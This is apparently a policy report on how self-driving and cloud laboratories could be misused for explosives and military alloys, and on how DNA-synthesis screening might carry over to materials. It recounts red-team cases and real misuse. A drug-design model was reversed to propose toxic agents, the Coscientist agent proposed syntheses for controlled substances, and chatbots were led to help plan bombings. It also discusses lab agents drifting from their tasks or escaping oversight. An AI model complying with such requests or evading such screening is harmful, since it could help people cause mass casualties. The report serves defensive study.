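Models of energetic materials have few examples to learn from, and ETC calls the field "data-sparse". New examples are hard to produce because someone has to make, isolate and purify each new molecule before measuring it, as LLNL (2021) noted. Safety rules also require manufacturers to limit how much energetic material is in one place at one time, which makes it hard to process racks of samples together, as other automated laboratories do.

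Researchers can fill some of the gaps with calculated data, but a model trained on calculations inherits their errors. The calculations may also cover only single molecules, whose properties are not enough to predict how a finished product will behave. That also depends on the product's internal structure, and therefore on how it was made. The review *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Energetic Materials by Design* covers how structure affects properties and performance. It leaves out manufacturing, a large omission for anyone hoping to turn a computer design into a real material, because so much work remains on how a process produces a structure.

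Even an accurate model leaves many molecules to test. In a hypothetical screen of a million molecules, 100 of them useful, a model that accepted all 100 but also wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would produce a shortlist of about 10,100, of which only about one in a hundred would be useful. The same problem arises in any search for something rare. A better model shortens the list, but someone still has to make the molecules on it.

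Metals are less dangerous to work with in the laboratory, but they too are hard to test. Their strength depends on structure at scales from nanometres to millimetres, so a thin film or a pressed powder may behave differently from a forged part of the same composition. Detailed measurements are also slow. Hufnagel and colleagues gave up some detail for speed by choosing an X-ray method that they estimate takes about a minute, compared with an hour for a common electron-microscope method and a day for near-atomic detail. At the National Academies workshop, Brad Boyce of Sandia National Laboratories added that materials vary at random, so two samples made the same way are never quite identical.

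The later tests can be even harder to arrange. For example, only a few national facilities can reproduce extreme flight conditions. Johns Hopkins APL's *Industrial Torch Fuels Faster Development of Materials for Extreme Environments* (2026) describes a cheap way to narrow the candidates first with a common industrial torch, which reduces the need for those facilities but doesn't eliminate it.

Self-driving laboratories produce data, so scarce data is not a permanent safeguard. The review of energetic materials recommends active learning, in which a model selects the experiments likely to be most informative, much as Clio's planner did. The Air Force Research Laboratory is already building facilities for autonomous synthesis, fabrication and measurement, according to the National Academy of Engineering. The data shortage could ease fairly soon for alloys but will probably last longer for energetic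 materials, because the equipment has to survive accidents and few sites can host it.

Rolling and forging are too hot, dirty and noisy to do beside precision lasers, so Hufnagel and colleagues expect the laboratories that process metals to remain physically separate from those that test them. If different organisations run the two, one may know only how a metal was made and the other only how well it performs, leaving neither able to screen the whole project.

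### Legitimate aims

Much of this research would make dangerous work safer. The heat resistance the Los Alamos group looks for matters in storage and transport as well as in use. Purdue University, which has a large energetics research centre, lists improvements in sensitivity (how easily a material goes off), toxicity and lifetime as the main reasons for developing new materials. The defence department has given the centre about $7 million to improve manufacturing. *Purdue Energetics Research Center aims to modernize manufacturing of energetic materials* gives the goals as larger-scale production, lower costs, safety and quality.

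Greater destructive power is often an aim of the same research. Purdue University (2020) described the Army's needs as better safety and sustainability while "significantly enhancing lethality". The alloy work is also openly military, and its applications at Texas A&M include tanks and protection against ballistics. These are lawful projects for a government customer, and a screening system that rejected them all would be useless to the laboratories most likely to do this work.

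A stated aim of improving safety is weak evidence that a project is harmless. The Los Alamos database covers both performance and thermal stability, so a researcher could use the same model to look for either. To tell an authorised project from an unauthorised one, a reviewer would need to know who will receive the results and who approved the work.

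## What evidence is there that these laboratories could be misused?

The evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers have steered a drug-design model toward toxic chemicals and asked an AI laboratory agent for illicit ones, but they made nothing in either case. Police and prosecutors have described attackers who asked chatbots about explosives, but none of those accounts mentions an automated laboratory. The case for screening self-driving laboratories therefore depends on how far these findings apply to explosives, propellants and military alloys.

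### Four possible sources of harm

Harm could come from a dishonest customer, an insider, an intruder or an agent that departs from its task, and a check that stops one may not stop the others.

A customer could lie about who they are or what the work is for. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium raised this concern mainly about chemical and biological weapons, arguing that cloud laboratories are a new kind of business to which export controls are hard to apply. This is a forecast, and the closest thing to a real case involves Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats. The scientists may not have meant harm, but a check of professional credentials might well have cleared all of them.

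The evidence is thinnest for misuse by insiders, such as technicians or graduate students, who already have legitimate access. The saboteur who mislabels a material in Tobias and Wahab is hypothetical. However, the Toronto laboratory had a real gap of the kind an insider could use, because its researcher could raise the limit on measurements without going through the approval step. Customer screening would not close such a gap.

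Intruders break in from outside, usually through the software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) called the country's biological research laboratories "compelling targets" for such attacks. During the pandemic, it saw a large volume of hostile activity by criminals and state-sponsored groups against healthcare and other organisations. This is decent evidence that intruders want what research organisations have, but little evidence that they would want to take over the robots, which is harder than copying files and easier to notice. For alloys, copying files may be the greater danger. Tobias and Wahab think that strong cybersecurity and clear human accountability can overcome the safety and security problems of self-driving laboratories, but nobody has tested this judgement on a laboratory doing sensitive materials work.

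An agent could also depart from its task without anyone intending harm. *The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud-Based Laboratories* (2025) discusses the prospect of AI systems in cloud laboratories becoming independent of human oversight. The measured evidence shows much milder problems, such as the premature measurement request that the Toronto laboratory's software refused. For materials, the likelier problem is that an agent drifts into a sensitive part of the search space. If the objective function rewards only performance, nothing steers the agent away from such a region, and it may not detect that it has entered one.

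Laboratories have little reason to publicise any of these incidents, so a quiet record is only mildly reassuring.

### Reversing a drug-design model

The best-known demonstration of misuse in AI chemistry took place entirely on a computer. It began with a conference on how new technologies might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, run by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against them. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, worked with two security specialists to find out how their drug-design software could be misused. Their 2022 paper describes the project as a thought experiment that evolved into "a computational proof". Ekins later presented the paper to the US National Academies in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

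Drug designers use generative models that propose and score molecules, normally penalising predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. The model produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to their paper as cited in Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022). The candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld the operational details.

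The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* seems right that the experiment showed the model was easy to redirect, but not whether the new structures were really as toxic as predicted. The output included known agents, which suggests that the search was heading in a meaningful direction. But predicting that a molecule is toxic does not show how to make it, or whether it would remain stable long enough to be used.

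*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls the result a wake-up call. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected to the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them". His objection is reasonable for attackers, who can choose from agents that chemists have known for decades, but weaker for states, because an unfamiliar agent might not appear on any control list.

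### Asking Coscientist for controlled substances

Coscientist was closer to a self-driving laboratory because it could write instructions for real equipment. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), the preprint that introduced the agent, includes a small misuse test. In 11 prompts, the developers asked it for controlled substances, including illegal drugs and a chemical weapon. For four of the prompts, it proposed a synthesis and tried to consult the documentation needed to carry it out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web. The developers ran none of the experiments.

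Eleven prompts are too few to estimate how often such an agent would comply. Even if they were a random sample, four out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69% (a 95% confidence interval). The underlying model, GPT-4, is also long out of date, and newer refusal tests are a better guide to current systems. The test is still useful as a record of what the agent did after it complied. Coscientist searched for the instructions needed to turn its text into an experiment, whereas a chatbot would only have produced the text.

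The developers thought the agent was much better at recognising known harmful compounds than new ones, which is a problem for screening materials research because the aim is usually to find something new. They also considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than a set of machines simply connected to the internet, because the provider can screen and monitor the work. The test therefore supports monitoring cloud laboratories more than avoiding them.

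### Do these results apply to explosives and alloys?

Only by analogy, because both studies concerned toxic or illicit chemicals.

The models used in these laboratories are probably also easy to redirect. An optimiser works the same way whatever its score measures, as the electrolyte search showed. With energetic materials, a user would not even have to reverse the objective, because legitimate researchers already seek high performance. The same model and objective function could serve an authorised defence project or an unauthorised one. Checking for a suspicious objective would have worked in the drug-design case, but here a reviewer might find nothing odd.

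Such a search would probably be less useful, however. Urbina and colleagues could draw on public toxicity data, while data on energetic materials is scarce. More work also remains after finding a promising molecule for an explosive than for a poison, because a poison's effect depends mostly on the molecule and the dose. And criminals have little need for a new explosive, because conventional ones already exist in quantity for mining and demolition.

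The two studies apply even less to alloys, and neither provides evidence on whether an AI agent would recognize that an alloy request was sensitive. A toxic molecule can be flagged by its name or its resemblance to a known chemical agent, but a strong, heat-resistant alloy resembles many others, most of which are used in engines and turbines.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

There is much firmer evidence that violent people use AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, reports in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) that it has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. This count does not measure how much the AI helped, so investigators' statements about individual cases also matter.

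On January 1, 2025, a US Army special forces soldier fatally shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025) reports that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he asked how much explosive he would need. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States where ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available online, along with warnings.

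Both statements can be true, but "game-changer" seems too strong for this case. The man had professional military training, and nearly a week after the explosion, officials still didn't know exactly what had set it off. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 killed the bomber, injured several other people and destroyed the building. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that the bomber had researched explosives a few months earlier. Prosecutors also alleged that another man had shipped him large quantities of an explosive precursor, stayed at his house for two weeks and joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. The department did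 not say how important the chatbot had been. If the allegations are right, the bomber also had a human supplier and partner, and the authorities could trace the purchases of physical materials.

Other reports come from researchers rather than the authorities. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

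The most detailed account concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. They told her that both of the group's factions had set up AI units and used chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and make explosive devices more powerful. Some were open to mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the group's use of AI has so far been conventional. Former members may exaggerate, and they may not know how much of any improvement came from the AI. Still, their accounts are evidence that an organisation used AI routinely, which is more worrying than a few searches by one man.

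Experts disagree about how much difference the chatbots make. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, who expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism concedes that a determined person can find most of the information anyway, but he worries that chatbots make this faster and easier, and that one could act as a "bomb-making coach" that answers follow-up questions. The models' safeguards are imperfect. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing.

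These cases are stronger evidence that some violent people will use whatever AI they can get than that self-driving laboratories would help them. These people used AI for advice, then bought the materials and did the dangerous work themselves. A self-driving laboratory would be useful to them mainly if it could do the dangerous work for them.

### Practical skill

Chemists have long relied on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as troubleshooting a procedure and sensing from experience what is about to go wrong. It also describes "hidden variables" that researchers rarely record, such as seasonal changes in laboratory conditions. A chatbot trained on written sources will miss some of this. That is one reason a beginner may fail even with plausible instructions,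 and with energetic materials that failure may be fatal.

A former Boko Haram fighter saw AI as a way round this problem. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). He was right that the danger of trial and error is a barrier, though it would be unwise to take his word for AI's accuracy. An automated laboratory could lower that barrier in a way that a chatbot can't, because the robots take the physical risk and the system's programs and equipment already contain the know-how of the people who built it.

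The clearest recent example is from biology. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents to turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that the system still relies on human expertise even when the person making the request has none. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. The published study doesn't establish that a novice could do dangerous work with it, or measure how much it would help one.

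AI is making some of the skill needed to operate software easier to replace. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents at RAND, an American research organisation, and found that they could handle the first steps of using specialist biological tools. The researchers concluded that this could lower the expertise a malicious user would need, and recommended further tests of whether agents can complete a design. There is apparently no equivalent study of energetic materials or alloys. A study comparing how far beginners got on a harmless stand-in task with and without an automated laboratory would be more informative than another list of alarming prompts.

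Whether lower skill requirements help an actor depends on what that actor already has. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes three kinds of actor. Low-resource actors are ordinary people limited to shops and consumer products. Moderate-resource actors are committed individuals or small groups with some knowledge and equipment, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. High-resource actors are states or organisations of comparable reach, which can recruit experts and work for years.

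Low-resource actors can't afford a self-driving laboratory and would struggle to use its output. States can build their own, and the US defence establishment is doing so. The groups in the middle may have the most to gain from renting one, because they know enough to ask sensible questions but lack the equipment or practical skill. For alloys, the middle group would instead consist of companies and procurement networks working for a government under export restrictions, and we can learn almost nothing about them from evidence about terrorists.

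### Does the sceptical case survive falling costs?

Sceptics have good reasons to think that this risk is small at present. Some of the reasons will last longer than others.

The strongest reason to doubt that these laboratories could be misused for bulk production is the small quantities they handle. Officials said that the Cybertruck in Las Vegas held 27 kilograms of pyrotechnic material. The dye reactions in Toronto each had a volume of 0.2 millilitres. If a customer of Emerald Cloud Lab ran the full 46,620 samples a year that the company advertises at that volume, the total would be about nine litres, including solvent. No sensible attacker would make anything in bulk this way. Cheaper robots would change this very little, because they would still be built for small samples. But small quantities offer little protection against a customer who only wants data on a propellant or an alloy.

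A cloud laboratory subscription currently costs far more than most lone attackers could pay, although a front company could afford one and a university researcher may have access through an employer. The cost is likely to fall as basic robots get cheaper, but probably more slowly for work on explosives, propellants and alloys, because a cheap pipetting robot does little to reduce the cost of a furnace or of a laboratory that can withstand accidents.

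There are also few providers. RAND's April 2025 survey covered 15 cloud laboratory organisations. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues on similar grounds that biosecurity specialists should concentrate on larger risks and avoid "crying wolf where there's only a pup". This is a fair criticism of inflated numbers. Having few providers also makes oversight easier, but only if all of them take part, because a dishonest customer could go to one that doesn't.

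Such counts can also miss laboratories. The same post quotes a US government definition that limits cloud laboratories to the life sciences, which would exclude a laboratory that made only metals or propellants. A count of providers also leaves out people who own their equipment, who will become more common as prices fall.

Human staff provide another safeguard, because someone who handles the samples may notice a strange order or an unexpected hazard, but how much they notice depends on the laboratory. When The Guardian visited Strateos in 2022, magnetic conveyor belts carried samples between workstations and robot arms put them in place. A technician who only refills the stores there would see the ingredients but not necessarily the experiment. Self-driving laboratories save money partly by reducing human contact with samples, which also weakens this safeguard. The loss would matter more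 for metal powders that look like any other delivery than for explosives, whose ingredients may look out of place in a general chemistry laboratory.

Finally, attackers have older and simpler methods. Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism, summarise the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and available off the shelf. A free chatbot fits nearly all of this description, which is consistent with the pattern of the known attacks, but a self-driving laboratory currently fits none of it. That could change, as it did for small drones, which became cheap consumer products. By 2017 the Islamic State was using modified ones to bomb Iraqi and US forces. By the same reasoning, a tabletop laboratory that anyone could buy and instruct in plain language would deserve more concern than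 any cloud laboratory does today.

This last objection is much weaker for a state that wants a better propellant or missile alloy. Without a self-driving laboratory, the state would rely on years of trial and error by trained staff, which such a laboratory is meant to shorten.

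## How does biosecurity screening work, and how much of it carries over to materials?

Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with known hazards, check the customer and ask an expert about anything doubtful. Customer checks, expert review and record-keeping would all work in a materials laboratory. Automatic comparison with known hazards mostly would not work, because nothing describes a material as completely as a sequence describes a strand of DNA.

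### From order to decision

Suppose a university biologist orders a gene online. The order contains the gene's sequence, written in four letters that stand for the nucleotides in DNA, and the customer's name, employer and address. The supplier cannot make the gene without the sequence, so it has the most important information before it starts work.

Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the order in short windows, each 200 nucleotides long under the US rules that applied until recently (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). A common method is to find the best match, the closest known sequence in a large public database. If that sequence belongs to a regulated organism or toxin, the software flags the order.

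Many flags are false alarms, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. UK guidance therefore excludes sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism. Lists of regulated organisms can also miss harmful sequences, and guidance from the US federal health department (HHS, 2023) recommended expanding screening over time to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

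The supplier also checks the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under the UK guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For some regulated organisms, the customer must also prove that they are legally allowed to have the sequence.

An expert then reviews the flagged orders, considering what the sequence does and whether it fits the customer's work. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) proposes a standard decision tree for the European Union with four outcomes: accept the order, refuse it, ask for more information or refer it to the authorities. It also proposes legal protection for suppliers who report a customer in good faith, since fear of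 a lawsuit may keep them from reporting.

### Industry standards

Screening grew out of concern about how easily people could obtain dangerous sequences. Scientists had already rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA when, in 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks. The same year, a US advisory board recommended that the government concentrate on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

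DNA suppliers started screening in the late 2000s, before most governments expected it. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which set common rules on what counts as a match, when to involve an expert and what records to keep. One aim was to stop customers from shopping around for a company that would not check. The consortium also includes suppliers in countries without national screening rules, such as BGI and other large companies in China.

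Screening was voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently. An international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, now gives all suppliers a common reference, and free screening software has reduced the cost of following it. But Peresson and Stadler point out that the standard covers only double-stranded DNA, not RNA.

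*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants to achieve by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers would be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. These are still goals after nearly two decades of screening, which suggests that a voluntary scheme for materials may not cover the whole market quickly.

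### Government rules in 2026

The biggest change this year came on November 5, when the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must have an approved screener check every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

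The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions.

The most important improvement is independent testing. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now write the standards, verify the screeners and test them with simulated misuse. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

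The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens falls outside federal funding. A supplier with both public and private customers may screen everyone but does not have to. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market, and a June 2026 open letter supports them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA.

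Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) summarises reactions first published in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

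The United Kingdom's screening guidance from October 2024 is voluntary, and there appears to be no binding rule yet. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) ("Britain tightens AI controls to prevent biological weapons") reported in August that the government planned stricter controls on the use of AI in gene-production technology.

The European Union is considering a law stricter than the American policy. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

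Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe estimate that compulsory EU screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, about 24 times those of voluntary measures. Such figures depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a catastrophe. The case for compulsory screening of materials would probably be weaker on this measure, because an explosion does not spread from person to person.

### AI-designed proteins

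Sequence comparison works best when new threats resemble known ones. AI tools for designing proteins make it less reliable, because they can propose proteins that differ in sequence from natural ones but may do the same job. In 2025, a paper in *Science* showed that this created weaknesses in DNA screening software. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) credits the researchers with exposing those weaknesses and helping to fix them.

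A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four recently repaired programs on short fragments of AI-redesigned proteins of concern. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which the new US policy applies. The other two did better after further upgrades.

This is good evidence that developers can fix screening software once someone shows them a weakness. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the proteins are, because screening does not test whether a redesigned protein would work. Horvitz still thinks other approaches are urgently needed, since the design tools will keep improving.

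The repairs were possible partly because the developers could agree on what their software should have caught. NIST has produced a test set of sequences, and Signature Science's *New Preprint* announces a comparison of several screening tools on it. Apparently no public test set exists for energetic materials or alloys. Without one, a laboratory could buy a materials screener and not know how much it misses. Mehta and Hopkins warn that, even for DNA, compulsory screening without sound tests could become a paperwork exercise.

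### AutoDNA and the rest of the experiment

A DNA supplier sees a customer's order but not the experiment that follows. A system like AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory that turns plain-language requests into DNA experiments, could plan and run many steps that a sequence check would never cover. In AutoDNA's demonstrations, AI agents improved a DNA synthesis procedure, and stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The work involved no cells or animals, and nothing suggests that it was dangerous.

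AutoDNA runs the agents' instrument code in a simulation before executing it, which Turner says might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. A harmful experiment with no such mistakes would pass this check. In a commentary on the study, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for screening proposed experiments before they begin.

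The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether the system had enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment in progress. These measures are sensible, but they are proposed additions to the laboratory, and nobody has tested them as a security system.

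A small prototype suggests that software could help to review whole experiments. In *OmnyraCloud*, Mathew used a language model to assess complete laboratory protocols, including how the steps might combine. It flagged all three worrying protocols and passed both harmless ones, while a standard sequence-screening tool flagged only one of the three. Five protocols are far too few to show how well the method works, since flagging three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The result illustrates that two checks can catch different things, and Mathew presents the tool as an aid to human reviewers, not a replacement.

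Biology also has rules for reviewing whole research projects. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. This kind of review is a closer model for materials than sequence screening is, because it starts with a project's purpose and possible results.

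### Biology and materials compared

The table below compares synthetic DNA with the two classes of material. It describes typical cases, and most entries have exceptions.

| | Synthetic DNA | Energetic materials | Weapons-relevant alloys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object checked | A sequence of letters | A compound or mixture, its form and its purpose | Composition, processing, measured properties and intended use |
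| Hazard list | Regulated pathogens and toxins, plus other sequences of concern | Known substances and some precursors, with new compounds easily missed | Broad classes of metal, often defined by properties or use |
| Number of suppliers | Specialist companies, plus makers of benchtop machines | Few for finished explosives, many for ordinary ingredients | Many for common metals and powders, fewer for specialised processing |
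| Dependence on quantity | Low where the product could lead to something that replicates | High for causing damage, low for obtaining data | High for making parts, low for obtaining data |
| Effect of processing | Little effect on what the sequence encodes, though using it takes skill | Large, because internal structure affects behaviour | Very large, because the same composition can perform very differently |
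| Ordinary uses | Medicine, vaccines and basic research | Mining, demolition, airbags and space launch | Aircraft, engines and power stations |

The biggest practical difference between biology and materials is in the suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins describe DNA synthesis as the main chokepoint in biology, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. DNA suppliers read the design as part of their job, but a company that sells metal powder doesn't need to know which alloy the customer will make, and a solvent supplier may serve thousands of ordinary factories.

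In a materials project, the closest counterpart to the DNA supplier is the laboratory that runs the experiment. It receives instructions detailed enough to carry out, and it can check several ingredients together. When users own the laboratory, no outside party checks their experiments. Biology has the same problem with benchtop synthesizers, so the new US policy builds the check into the machine.

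Both fields have hazard lists, but a list leads to screening only if someone is required to use it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites the example of France, which added synthetic DNA and RNA to its regulated lists without telling suppliers how to screen orders. Similarly, governments publish control lists for materials but apparently no standard procedure for checking an autonomous experiment against them.

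### Why a material has no sequence

A DNA sequence is useful to a screener because it specifies the product almost completely, it exists before the product is made, and its similarity to other sequences usually indicates a similar function.

The large number of possible sequences also helps screening. With four choices at each position, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, so an exact match of that length with a gene from a dangerous virus is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The order may still be legitimate, but the match gives an expert something specific to investigate.

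Five metals, with proportions set in steps of 5 percentage points, can form only 24!/(20! × 4!) = 10,626 alloy compositions, including those that leave out one or more of the metals. Civilian and military alloys share this much smaller space, so a match would be weak evidence of the work's purpose, and a close but non-matching alloy might perform just as well. Finer steps would add more compositions, but mostly ones that are nearly identical to each other.

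Screening for single-compound explosives is closer to DNA screening. Chemists can write a molecule's structure as a line of text, which software can compare with a list of known explosives. This is worth doing because it would catch straightforward requests for well-known compounds. But similarity is a less reliable guide to how a molecule behaves than to what a gene does, because a small change to a molecule can greatly alter its behaviour, while genes that share an ancestor often have similar functions. Many explosives and propellants are mixtures, and their ingredients may have ordinary uses.

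A metal's strength depends on its processing as well as its composition, but a formula or list of ingredients does not record the processing. A reviewer who saw only the composition could therefore approve a sensitive project or hold up a harmless one.

The timing of screening also differs. A DNA supplier can examine the complete sequence before making anything, but a materials laboratory often runs an experiment because nobody knows how the sample will perform, so the information that makes an alloy sensitive may not exist until the experiment is over. Even a crystal structure predicted by computer has to be made and measured, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

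The nearest equivalent to a sequence would be a project file containing the ingredients, processing, measured properties and intended use. Software could search such a file, but different organisations might hold different parts of it. The contents would also accumulate gradually, so screeners would need to check the file at the start and again as results came in.

### When the hazard list is itself sensitive

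A screener has to know what is dangerous, and that knowledge can also help an attacker. In biology, the names of regulated pathogens are public, but a precise list of the sequences that make them harmful would be more useful to an attacker, particularly if it included little-known ones.

The problem could be worse for alloys. An entry as broad as "high-strength metals" would flag much of the aerospace industry. Separating military alloys from civilian ones might require listing compositions, processing conditions and performance figures, which together would be close to a design. Any detail added to help a reviewer would also help a competitor or a foreign weapons programme.

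Someone can use a model that predicts hazards to search for them, as Urbina and colleagues did with their toxicity model. Even if it were labelled a screening tool, a model that recognised dangerous energetic materials by predicting their performance would be a ready-made objective function for finding higher-performing ones.

One solution is to let laboratories use the list without seeing it. Peresson and Stadler propose a central EU service for sequences of concern, with several levels of access and strong security. SecureDNA, an existing screening system, uses cryptography to check sequences without exposing its database. A materials service could similarly keep its model on a protected server and return only "proceed" or "ask a reviewer". That would reveal less than a numerical score, which an automated search could try to improve.

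Even short answers can reveal information if a user can ask enough questions. Mathew recommends limiting and logging submissions, and warns that detailed explanations meant for honest reviewers could also help someone evade detection. Monrad and colleagues make a related argument for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that public policies should not make it easy to work out which suppliers might let a bad order through. Such secrecy partly conflicts with openness, because outsiders cannot judge a secret screener. Independent testers would therefore need confidential access and would have to publish at least the screener's overall error rates.

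Testing can also create legal problems. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that US export controls may apply to confidential test results, and that sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the same American office can count as an export. They discuss biological tests but note that chemical and nuclear tests raise similar problems. Materials research is very international, so the expert best qualified to review a flagged project might be a foreign national with whom the laboratory can't easily share the details.

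### What transfers

Customer screening carries over best because it depends little on the product. A cloud laboratory can verify a customer's identity and employer whether the order is for a gene or a metal sample, and the British practice of updating customer details every 18 months would suit a long subscription. The laboratory would also need to ask questions such as who will receive the results, in which country, and whether a government has authorised the work, and for alloys the answers may be more informative than the composition.

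These checks also have the same weaknesses as biosecurity checks. A front company can have genuine registration papers, and a qualified scientist can misuse a legitimate account. Honest suppliers may lose business to those that ask fewer questions, which is one reason for proposals to form a consortium of cloud laboratories.

Expert review transfers well to materials, but a laboratory would need access to explosives engineers and metallurgists rather than molecular biologists. These reviewers could use the same four outcomes that Peresson and Stadler propose for DNA. Asking for more information would probably be the most common outcome, because so many materials have ordinary uses. The software would have to flag cases selectively, since even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm a small team.

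Independent testing should also transfer to materials, although someone would first have to build the test cases. These could include realistic but harmless projects and sensitive ones that authorised specialists hold securely. A screener that labels a request correctly is of little use if the laboratory runs the experiment anyway. As with AutoDNA, Turner advises testing the complete system, including whether it stops a prohibited experiment before it runs.

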